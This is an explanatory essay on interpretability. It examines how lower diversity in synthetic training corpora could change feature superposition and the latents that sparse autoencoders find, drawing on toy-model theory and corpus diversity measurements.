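# How lower diversity in synthetic training text could change superposition and the features sparse autoencoders find

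## Features, superposition and synthetic text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which every layer then rewrites. The length of this list is the model's width, which is a few thousand for many models. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. Much of their work relies on the superposition hypothesis, which is that an activation vector holds far more separate pieces of information than it has entries, and that which pieces it holds depends largely on the statistics of the training text. A growing share of training text now comes from other language models, and these statistics can differ between generated and human text. That could change both what a model stores and what researchers find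 when they study its activations. There is a fair amount of theory on the first effect, but very little direct experiment on either.

### What a feature is

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which set most of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a token referring to a specific famous person. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, later found what look like features of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One responds to passages about Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work as well as to her name, so it seems to track the person rather than just her name.

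Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. Write f_i for the strength of feature i on a given token (zero if the feature is absent) and w_i for its direction. The activation vector is then a plain sum:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

If the token is about Franklin, the sum includes her direction, and a later layer can detect this by measuring how far h points that way. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which is more a working assumption than an established fact. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" and committed to none. Some representations also need more than one direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

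The word "feature" is used loosely, both for something that occurs in the data and for something that has a direction in the model. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which can exist whether or not any model computes it. By this definition, a corpus can contain features that a particular model fails to store. Theoretical work often uses the word this way, which is harmless as long as the two meanings stay separate.

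### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If features had to be at right angles, a model of width 4,096 could represent at most 4,096 of them. Giving each notable scientist a feature could use up all of these, leaving none for cities, chemical compounds, programming errors or turns of phrase.

Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is the inner product of unit vectors along them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, and the number of directions that fit under a fixed small overlap grows exponentially with the dimension. Text also makes it easier to fit more features, because nearly every feature is absent from nearly every token. For example, a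 feature for Rosalind Franklin would normally be absent from a sentence about tax law.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder be able to read the features back to within a stated error. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition, including sets that no later layer could use.

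The price is interference, the contribution that other active features make to the readout of a given feature because their directions overlap. Suppose a later layer reads feature i along a direction v_i, which in the simplest case is w_i itself. With ⟨ , ⟩ for the inner product, the result is

⟨v_i, h⟩ = ⟨v_i, w_i⟩ f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨v_i, w_j⟩ f_j

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. For example, 100 other features might be active at strength 1, each overlapping the readout by 1/64. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave an error of about 10/64, or 0.16, against a signal of 1. If they all have the same sign, the error is about 1.6, which is larger than the signal. A network can remove small errors by ignoring readings below a threshold, but this doesn't work when the error is larger than the signal.

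Garg and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines. They considered n features, each with a strength between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active at once. If every pair of feature directions overlaps by less than ε/k, the interference from any k active features is at most about ε. Random directions meet this condition at a width of order k² log n, for a fixed ε. Garg and colleagues also proved that no purely linear readout can do much better, so the required width grows almost with the square of k. With elaborate nonlinear decoding, the width grows only roughly in proportion to k, but it is doubtful that one layer of a network can do such decoding.

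For synthetic text, it matters that k² log n depends much more on the number of features active at once (k) than on the total number (n). Doubling k multiplies it by four, while going from one million total features to two million raises it by about 5 percent. The theorem shows only that a suitable arrangement exists. Whether training finds one, and which features it leaves out, depends on how often each feature appears and how much an error on it increases the loss. The main evidence on this comes from small "toy" networks.

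### Polysemantic neurons

Interpretability researchers first encountered superposition through single neurons. A neuron is one entry of the activation vector in a layer that processes each entry separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

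Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although many discussions treat polysemanticity as a measure of it. Polysemanticity describes one unit, while superposition is a claim about a whole set of directions. Superposition does produce polysemantic neurons, because features that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample to the reverse inference, in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

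Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic because of the way language models learn. Suppose four equally likely properties, A to D, never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, although there is no superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adds that several features can also end up on one neuron by accident, even when that is not the best use of it.

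So a change in polysemanticity after a change in training data does not by itself show that superposition has changed. The choice of test text can also distort the measurement. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe would look less polysemantic than it is on a test corpus without Korean.

### Sparse autoencoders

Since neurons are poor units of analysis, researchers try to estimate the feature directions, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained on the activation vectors of a finished model. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and sets negative results to zero. This produces a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a latent. The decoder assigns each latent a direction and rebuilds the activation as the sum of those directions, each weighted by the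 value of its latent. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. This penalty keeps most latents at zero. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (this average is called L0), and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations (the explained variance).

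Many papers, including those by Bricken and Templeton, call the latents "features". The habit is unfortunate, because nothing in the training objective checks whether a latent matches anything the model uses. A latent is an estimate. Sometimes it is a good one, and the Franklin example above rests on one that looks convincing, but the known ways of going wrong are not exotic:

- The number of latents is a setting that the researcher picks, so it does not count features. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, about 65 percent of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.
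- An SAE can split one feature into many latents. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, where a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the SAE's own objective than the best dictionary of two.
- A latent can have holes. In one SAE, a latent for words that begin with S stayed silent on "short", because a separate latent for that word had taken over the information about its first letter. Researchers call this absorption.

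An SAE's training text can differ from the text that trained the model, which hardly matters when the data stay fixed but matters a lot when they change. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* presents a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on a large corpus without Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on that model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, although training would not have led the model to set aside a direction for it. Any comparison of "human" and "synthetic" SAEs therefore has to keep track of both the model's training corpus and the SAE's.

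### Two meanings of "synthetic data"

In this literature, "synthetic data" refers to two unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues use the term for the lists of random numbers on which they trained small networks. Each number represents one feature and is zero with a set probability; otherwise, it is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) use the term for text that a language model generated, which they then used to train the next version of that model.

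It is safer to call the random vectors "toy data" and to call training text that a language model has written or rewritten a "synthetic corpus", because the two support different conclusions. With toy data, the experimenter sets how often each feature occurs and can check afterwards which ones the network stored. Nobody has the true list of features for a synthetic corpus or for the model, so every count is indirect. A toy experiment can show what would happen if a feature became rarer, but not whether any feature is rarer in generated text.

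### Four ways for data to change

To say that generated text is "less diverse" is too vague to connect with any of this theory. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a study of toy networks, describes its data by how often each feature fires and by how many fire together on average. With the total number of features and their pattern of co-occurrence added, there are four quantities that could shift between a human corpus and a synthetic one:

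- how many features occur at all (n);
- how often each of them occurs, its firing probability (p_i);
- how many are active at once, on average (E, which equals the sum of all the p_i);
- which features occur together.

For real text, each of these needs a stand-in, such as distinct words, named people, topics or repeated phrases. Frequency also depends on the unit of counting. A generated biography that repeats "Franklin" in every sentence raises her frequency per token but not per document.

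The four can change separately. For example, a corpus might have 1,000 common features, each active on 2 percent of inputs, and 100,000 rare ones, each active on one input in 100,000. The common features contribute 20 to E and the rare ones contribute 1, for a total of 21. Suppose a model then imitates this corpus with cautious sampling settings, which favour the likeliest next tokens and, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), prune rare events from the output. In the extreme case, every rare feature disappears. The corpus loses 99 percent of its features, but E falls only from 21 to 20, and the measured richness of a typical passage barely changes.

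Suppose next that the generator also writes denser prose than people do, so that each surviving feature is active on 3 percent of inputs. E is now 30. The corpus is far less diverse by the first measure but more than 40 percent richer by the third. According to the theory, having fewer features reduces the required width, while having more of them active at once increases it. Replacing k with E in k² log n (a rough substitution, because k is a maximum and E an average) gives a required width about a fifth higher than for the original corpus, even though nearly all of its features are gone. Nothing suggests that real synthetic corpora have these numbers, but the example shows why we can't safely infer less superposition from less diverse text.

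Co-occurrence can change while the other three quantities stay the same. Two independent features that each appear in 1 percent of inputs will appear together in one input out of 10,000. If a generator has a stock phrase that always includes both, they appear together in one out of 100, with n, both firing probabilities and E unchanged. Most of the early theory cannot account for such a change because it assumes that features occur independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to store which words appear in passages of internet text, and found the standard account incomplete because, when features tend to occur together, the overlap between their directions can help the network reconstruct them, so interference is not purely harmful.

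## What generated text loses and what it keeps

Researchers can partly determine whether these four quantities differ between human and generated text by counting what occurs in each. A language model writes by drawing one token at a time from a set of probabilities, and several steps in this process favour common words, topics and facts over the many very rare ones, known as the tail. How much of the tail survives depends heavily on the material the generator works from.

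### How generation thins the tail

The losses begin when the generator is trained. A model learns reasonable probabilities for things that appear thousands of times in its training text, but it has little evidence about something that appears twice, so it spreads probability over plausible substitutes. For the birthplace of an obscure chemist, it might assign 60 percent to London, 30 percent to Paris, 6 percent to Manchester and 0.01 percent to each of 400 small towns, one of which is correct.

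Decoding, the procedure that picks actual tokens from these probabilities, then makes the imbalance worse. Three settings are common:

- Temperature (T) raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A value below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest.
- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.

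Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) generated the text for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. In the chemist example, this temperature cuts the combined share of the 400 towns from 4 percent to about 0.1 percent and raises that of London and Paris to 97 percent. Top-p then removes Manchester and all the towns. If the model had the same probabilities for a million obscure chemists, it would write that every one of them was born in London or Paris. One reason to accept this is that the low-probability tokens include most of the model's mistakes as well as its rare truths.

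These settings act on a token's probability in its context, and a word that is rare in the language can be very likely in context. If the prompt contains a web page that names the chemist's home town, the model will usually give that name a high probability, so decoding will not exclude it. This is the main reason to expect rewritten text to keep more of the tail than text a model writes from memory.

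Finally, a finite sample misses some rare items by chance. If an item has frequency q and the generator draws N independent samples, the item is absent from all of them with probability

(1 − q)^N

For q = one in a million and N = one million, the chance that the item never appears is 37 percent, even though its expected number of occurrences is one. Similarly, if a perfect generator produced a corpus the same size as a human one, it would miss about 37 percent of the items that occur once in the human corpus, whatever the corpus size. Generating ten times as much text would reduce this to about 0.005 percent, but extra text would not recover items whose probability decoding has set to zero.

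In a closed loop, where the next model learns only from this output, a missing item cannot return. Suppose each model learns the frequencies in its training text exactly and writes a corpus of the same size. The probability that the one-in-a-million item has disappeared is 37 percent after one round, 73 percent after five and 84 percent after ten. Its expected number of copies stays at one, so if it survives ten rounds, it has about six copies on average. Chance alone therefore reduces the number of features that occur (n) but not, on average, the number active at once (E), because the same amount of activity is spread over fewer features.

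### Model collapse and the replies to it

In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on model output lose the tail of the data distribution, and later most of its variety. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention with *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained each generation of a model on text from the one before. Rare events disappeared first, and later generations became steadily worse at modelling human text. Dohmatob and colleagues made stronger claims in two papers that year. By Kang and colleagues' account, *A Tale of Tails* found serious damage after a single round, and *Strong Model Collapse* found that collapse could occur in a small model when only 1 percent of the training data was synthetic.

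Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse occurs when each generation's output replaces the real data, but not when it is added to the real data. If the real data is kept, the next model can still learn about an item in the tail that the generator never produces, but that item becomes rarer in the pool. For example, if nine rounds each add as much generated text as there was real text at the start, and none of the generated text mentions a certain fact, that fact ends up at a tenth of its original frequency.

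Kang and colleagues tested a single round at much larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens and measured how well each predicted human writing from a range of sources. Models trained only on rephrased web pages did no better than models trained on ordinary web text, and on the fitted trend the larger ones would do somewhat worse. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Models trained only on generated textbooks did clearly worse, which they take as consistent with collapse, though that seems to me too strong as a general verdict on textbooks.

 

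Textbooks also differ from the test texts in style and subject, which would raise the loss even without collapse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens.

Fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a small specialised dataset, gives similar results. One round of training on a model's own output can make it worse at predicting human text, but does not always do so, and using output from several models can improve its predictions instead. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers to about 13,500 questions, then measured its perplexity on human-written answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The model's perplexity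 was 8.33 before fine-tuning. Training on its own answers raised this to 11.04, while training on answers from four different models lowered it to 6.88 and training on human answers to 4.34. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a round of training on its own answers made almost no difference.

### Invented, rephrased and expanded text

Synthetic corpora differ in where their content comes from. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between text that a model writes from its own knowledge and text that it rephrases from an existing source. Corpora that expand a chosen set of seed documents fall between the two.

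Cosmopedia is a well-known corpus of invented text. It contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, which a model wrote from prompts on a predefined set of topics. The prompts set the topics, but most of the facts and nearly all the wording come from the generator, so every step of tail loss applies in full. The textbooks of Kang and colleagues are also invented text, although each one began with a web page. The generator turned the page into an outline of ten chapters and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, so it could include details missing from the outline only if it supplied them from memory.

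Rephrasing keeps the source in the prompt. One of Kang and colleagues' examples is a shop listing for a Porsche intercooler, with scraps of site navigation and a list of every model year from 1978 to 1989. The rewritten article keeps the cooling figures and fitting instructions, drops the navigation and shortens the list to "from 1978 to 1989". This removes ten years from the text's vocabulary with almost no loss of information. A second version, written as questions and answers, keeps all twelve years but garbles a fact. One question is about the cooling area of the standard unit, and the answer given is that it is 100 percent more than that of the standard unit.

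How often this happens depends on the generator. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter model turn 1,000 web documents into tasks such as questions with answers. An automatic judge rated only 34.8 percent of the results as faithful to their source. After they trained the generator with a reward for faithfulness, the judge rated 96.1 percent as faithful. The same judge had supplied the reward, so this comparison favors the trained version. Yu and Xiong also extracted names from the new texts and compared them with the sources. The share of texts scoring above 80 percent on this check rose from 62 to 76 percent, a much smaller gain. Because the names came from the new texts, the check catches invented names better than omitted ones.

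A model that rephrases text may also invent some of it. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter model to treat web pages as rough drafts and improve them, filling gaps where necessary. Most rewrites stayed close to their source in meaning. The model added or changed the most when the page was very short or a jumble of unrelated items, such as a product listing. A rare name or number on such a page may appear nowhere else in the corpus.

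SYNTH, which Langlais released in 2025, is an example of the expanded kind, where a person chooses seed documents and a model writes many texts from them. Facts in the seeds can become far more frequent than they are on the web, and topics without a seed may be missing. Compared with a web corpus, this should produce fewer features with more even frequencies, though this is inferred from the method, not measured.

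### How much generated text goes into training

According to Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the makers of the Nemotron-CC corpus rephrased two trillion tokens, and several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens. Niklaus and colleagues also released FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. Maini and colleagues list Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrased text or gains from it.

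The share of synthetic text in training data is easier to find for experiments than for commercial models. Maini and colleagues used 40 percent in their main comparisons, and Niklaus and colleagues used 50 percent by default. Kang and colleagues found that the best share settled near 30 percent for rephrased text. For synthetic textbooks, the best share was often below 5 percent in small training runs and higher in larger ones.

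These shares limit how much damage a single round can do. If a fraction s of the training text is synthetic and a feature never occurs in that part, its frequency in the whole mixture is (1 − s) times its frequency in the human text. At 30 percent synthetic text, the feature loses 30 percent of its frequency, and at 50 percent it loses half. For the recipes in these experiments, the realistic worry is that rare features become somewhat rarer. Features vanishing altogether is a concern mainly for models trained on synthetic text alone.

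### Counting words and phrases

The simplest measure of diversity is the range of words. Kang and colleagues counted how often each token occurred in their web text, their three synthetic corpora and their test texts. They found that the web text had the widest range of tokens and used them slightly more evenly, but they describe the shrinkage in the synthetic corpora as slight. Generation made some tokens rarer and others more common, and some of these tokens have little to do with knowledge. A Danish word, a Turkish word fragment and a paragraph break were among the tokens that were common in the test texts but rare in some training corpora. The web text had unusually few tokens that combine a full stop with a paragraph break, and the question-and-answer corpus had unusually many colons.

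Schaffelder and Gatt found a larger gap in fine-tuning data. They took a set of questions with human-written answers and had 12 models, from 7 billion to several hundred billion parameters, supply new answers. They then fitted Heaps' law, which describes how vocabulary grows with the length of a text:

V(n) = K n^β

Here n is the number of tokens (not the number of features), V is the number of distinct words, and K and β are fitted constants. A lower β means vocabulary grows more slowly as the text gets longer. β was 0.618 for the human answers and between 0.531 and 0.576 for all 12 models. On the fitted curves, a million tokens contain about 64,000 distinct words for human answers and about 46,000 for GPT-4o.

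The gap depends on whether the texts are compared per token or per question answered. Generated text is less varied per token, but not in short samples. By the same curves, GPT-4o has the larger vocabulary in samples shorter than about 5,000 tokens, so a reader of a few answers would not notice any narrowing. Generated text is also more varied per question, because GPT-4o's answers were nearly three times as long as the human ones. Over the whole dataset, the curves imply about 83,000 distinct words for GPT-4o and 66,000 for the human writers.

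Schaffelder and Gatt also report a diversity score based on Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences texts share. Their version runs from 0 to 100, with higher values for less overlap. Human answers scored 89.15, and the averages for small, medium and large models were 82.30, 80.27 and 82.01, so diversity did not rise with model size. The paper's overall synthetic average of 79.60 is inconsistent with these group averages because it is lower than all three. The text also describes the score as overlap between different answers, but the results table describes it as overlap within each answer. If the table is right, length could explain part of the gap between human and synthetic scores, because longer answers have more room for repetition.

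To control for length, Nguyen and colleagues drew equal numbers of tokens from filtered web text and from four kinds of synthetic text, then counted the distinct pairs of adjacent words. The web text had the most. Their own rewrites came a close second, slightly ahead of Wikipedia-style rephrasing, extracted knowledge and question-and-answer pairs. When they compared equal numbers of documents instead, the extracted knowledge and question-and-answer pairs fell further behind.

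The human-written text in this comparison had already lost much of its variety. Nguyen and colleagues used the top 10 percent of a web collection, as ranked by a quality classifier, and such a filter can remove rare topics just as a generator can. About 82 percent of the documents behind their selected rewrites ranked below that top 10 percent. Rewriting can therefore bring back subjects that filtering removes, even if it describes them in more uniform language.

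### Predictability and meaning

Word counts don't detect text that uses a normal vocabulary in very predictable ways. Yu and Xiong therefore used a 400-million-parameter model, trained on 61.2 billion tokens of web text, to measure the perplexity of web documents and rephrased versions of them. The web documents had a long tail of high values, which came from texts that the model predicted badly. Versions rephrased by a 1-billion-parameter generator that had not been trained for faithfulness had lower, more tightly clustered values and lacked that tail. Training the generator for faithfulness brought the distribution much closer to that of the web documents, although a gap remained.

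Part of the missing tail is probably junk. Web pages contain stray menu text, broken sentences and fragments misplaced by scraping, which are all hard to predict. In one of Yu and Xiong's examples, the rephraser removes a chemical name that had ended up in a sentence about plant embryos. Removing such noise would lower perplexity without removing any facts, so the perplexity curve alone cannot distinguish lost noise from lost facts.

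On the fine-tuning answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median perplexity of 7.04 for those written by humans, 2.60 for those from other models of similar size and 1.32 for its own. The lower perplexities on model answers show that the models' phrasing agrees closely, though predictably worded answers can still vary in content.

Measures of meaning show much less narrowing. Schaffelder and Gatt converted 5,000 sentences into vectors representing their meaning and averaged the distance between pairs. The average was 0.971 for human text and 0.951 for synthetic text, where higher values mean greater diversity. They suggest that the questions largely determine what the answers are about, which seems right. The test shows that models give varied answers to a varied list of questions, but it doesn't show what they would write about if they chose the subjects themselves.

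Yu and Xiong's other check on meaning measures how far texts drift from their sources more than how much diversity is lost. They sorted 500 web texts into eight clusters and checked which cluster each rephrased version fell into. With the faithful generator, 99.2 percent stayed in their original cluster, compared with 42.2 percent with the untrained one. But a corpus can drift a long way and still be just as varied, and eight clusters are far too coarse to show the loss of a rare fact.

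### Broader text and better models

A narrower corpus can train a better model than a broader one. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary web text covered the widest range of tokens and had the token frequencies closest to those of the test texts, but models trained on mixtures with about 30 percent rephrased text predicted the test texts better.

Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar when they relaxed their quality filter from the top 10 percent of web pages to the top 20 percent. This doubled the amount of distinct text, but the average score of a 1-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks fell from 0.289 to 0.282, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score barely changed. Rewrites alone did worse than web text, scoring 0.270 with the smaller model. Mixing rewrites with web text did best, at 0.299. At 7 billion parameters, the mixture scored 0.445, compared with 0.420 for the same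 web text alone and 0.425 for twice as much web text.

The mixture probably succeeds because the two sources have different gaps. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted document vectors, their rewrites and the web texts occupied noticeably different regions. Rephrasing can also make a rare form of text common. Maini and colleagues estimate that conversation makes up less than 4 percent of web text, so adding a large question-and-answer corpus makes it many times more common. A synthetic corpus can therefore be less diverse than web text and still make the mixture more diverse.

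Maini and colleagues go further and argue that diversity is critical in long training runs. Models trained on their corpus, BeyondWeb, kept gaining on models trained on ordinary web text, while the gains from Cosmopedia and from a single question-and-answer style levelled off. BeyondWeb uses many styles and formats, which fits the argument, but the evidence is a set of training curves, with no measurement of the corpora's diversity. Repetition could also account for much of the levelling off. Cosmopedia has about 27 billion tokens, and a run of one trillion tokens with 40 percent synthetic text needs 400 billion, so the model would have seen Cosmopedia about 15 times. Maini and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the argument, because they work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

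Niklaus and colleagues likewise conclude that diverse output matters more than consistent formatting. Their comparison of existing corpora is harder to interpret as a test of diversity, because the corpora also differ in topic, format and generator. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters for 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. DCLM, a filtered web corpus, scored 13.77. SYNTH scored 10.03 and Cosmopedia 10.33, but the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC scored 13.54.

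Benchmark scores detect tail loss poorly because most of the tests cover widely known facts, common sense or the content of a supplied passage. A model could lose its knowledge of thousands of obscure people and places with almost no drop in its scores.

### Measuring coverage with a sparse autoencoder

All the measures so far use stand-ins for features. *Less is Enough* (2026) comes closer to measuring the diversity of features themselves by looking at which SAE latents a dataset activates. In principle, this only requires running an existing model over a reference corpus and the new dataset, recording which latents activate on each, and listing those that activate only on the reference corpus. This can detect gaps that word counts miss, because two sentences with no words in common can activate the same latent, and a single unusual sentence can activate one that a million ordinary sentences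 do not.

However, the list of missing latents cannot include every missing feature. If the model's own training text lacked a topic, the model may have no feature for the SAE to find. If the model does represent the topic but the topic was rare in the SAE's training data, it may not get its own latent. Both problems are worst for rare topics, which generated text is likely to lack.

If human text contains 10,000 features and the SAE has latents for only the 6,000 most common, a synthetic corpus could lose 3,000 of the other 4,000 and still make every latent fire. Measured coverage would be 100 percent even though 30 percent of the features were gone. Coverage also counts a latent that fires once the same as one that fires a million times, unless the researcher records frequencies too. A fall in coverage is therefore good evidence that features are missing, provided that the latents are reliable,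 but full coverage is weak evidence that the corpus has kept them all.

### From changes in text to the four quantities

In the table, "measured" means that a study counted something in the text, such as words or tokens, as a stand-in for features. Every link between those counts and features is inferred.

| Change in the text | Number of features (n) | Firing probability (p_i) | Mean active features (E) | Co-occurrence |
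|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct words per token (Kang and colleagues; Schaffelder and Gatt) | Lower: measured for words, inferred for features | Lower in the tail: measured for tokens, inferred for features | Direction unknown | Direction unknown |
| Fewer distinct word pairs (Nguyen and colleagues) | Possibly lower: inferred | Higher for stock phrases: inferred | Direction unknown | Stronger: measured for adjacent words, inferred for features |
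| More predictable text (Yu and Xiong) | Possibly lower: inferred | Lower for unusual content: inferred from measured perplexity | Direction unknown | Stronger: inferred |
| Topics limited by prompts or seeds | Lower: inferred | Higher for chosen topics, zero for some others: inferred | Little change: inferred | Stronger within chosen topics: inferred |
| Rare facts omitted or replaced | Lower: inferred | Lower for the true facts: inferred | Little change: inferred | Common substitutes appear in new contexts: inferred |
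| One format used throughout, such as questions and answers | Little change in a mixture: inferred | Higher for the format: measured for tokens such as colons | Direction unknown | Stronger between format and content: inferred |
| Summaries that pack more into each token (Maini and colleagues) | Little change: inferred | Higher for the content that remains: inferred | Higher: inferred | Direction unknown |

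## How frequency and sparsity decide which features a model stores

A change in any of these quantities matters only if it alters what a network stores, and nobody can observe that directly in a language model. Most of the theory comes instead from a network that researchers train on toy data and that is small enough to analyse by hand.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues introduced the network that most later work uses. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature, and most of them are zero. The network compresses this list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

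h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights in which column i is the direction w_i of feature i. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and b holds a learned offset, or bias, for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error

Σ_i I_i (x_i − y_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts.

The network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store it. Each output is therefore a signal plus interference, shifted by the bias and cut off at zero. If a feature's direction has a length near zero, the feature adds almost nothing to h, and the network has in effect dropped it.

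Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most valuable features at right angles and ignores the rest. The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile because setting negative values to zero can remove some of the interference between features.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension, so h is a single number. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its strength when active is uniform between 0 and 1.

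One option is to store only the first feature, so that h = x_1. The network then recovers feature 1 perfectly. For feature 2 it can only output a constant, and the best constant leaves an average squared error of

p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to point the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x_1 − x_2. Elhage and colleagues call this an antipodal pair. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.7, then h = 0.7. The first output is 0.7, and the second is ReLU(−0.7), or 0, so both are correct. Errors arise only when both features are active. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, each wrong by 0.4. The squared error in such cases averages 1/3, and they occur with probability p², so the average over all inputs is

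p²/3

When two features are each active on 1 percent of inputs, dropping one gives a loss of about 0.0033, while storing both as an antipodal pair gives about 0.000033, a hundredth as much. The pair has the lower loss until each feature is active on 4/7 of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. They found sharp boundaries between three outcomes, in which the network dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension.

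The same comparison works for larger networks. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore consider adding one feature to a network that already stores m features at right angles. They show that the benefit is proportional to the probability that the new feature fires, and the penalty is proportional to the probability that it co-occurs with the existing feature it is paired with. For rare, independent features, the benefit is always larger, so storing exactly m features is never optimal.

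A model can benefit from storing a feature even if it is rare. Suppose feature 1 fires on 1 percent of inputs and feature 2 on one in a million. Storing feature 2 as well brings only a tiny benefit, but it also adds very little interference, because the two features almost never fire together. The benefit and the interference shrink in proportion, so storing both features is still worthwhile. The model drops a rare feature only when other features would make better use of the space.

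Elhage and colleagues showed this with five features in two dimensions. When each was active on 5 percent of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon. As one feature became rarer, the other four directions moved towards it and left it less room. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with no direction for the fifth feature. That feature was still active on about 2 percent of inputs, far more often than most features a language model might store, so it lost its direction because it was rare relative to the other four.

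### Capacity as a shared budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this competition into a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. It is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all others and 0 for a dropped feature. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed m.

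In the best allocation, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. Some features are so valuable that more capacity would still be worthwhile after they fill a whole dimension. Others receive none, because even a small amount of capacity would reduce the loss more if it went to another feature.

Sharing a dimension also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first half of a dimension helps a feature more than the second half. If returns increase, splitting a dimension between two features helps less than giving it all to one, so every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing. Scherlis and colleagues found diminishing returns for sparse inputs and increasing returns for dense ones.

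Which features share dimensions can be calculated exactly for a different toy network, which computes a weighted sum of squared features instead of rebuilding its input. The result depends on kurtosis (k), a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features share dimensions only if their values lie between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a threshold set so that the capacities of all features add up to m. The most valuable feature in superposition can therefore be at most (k − 1)/2 times as valuable as the least valuable one.

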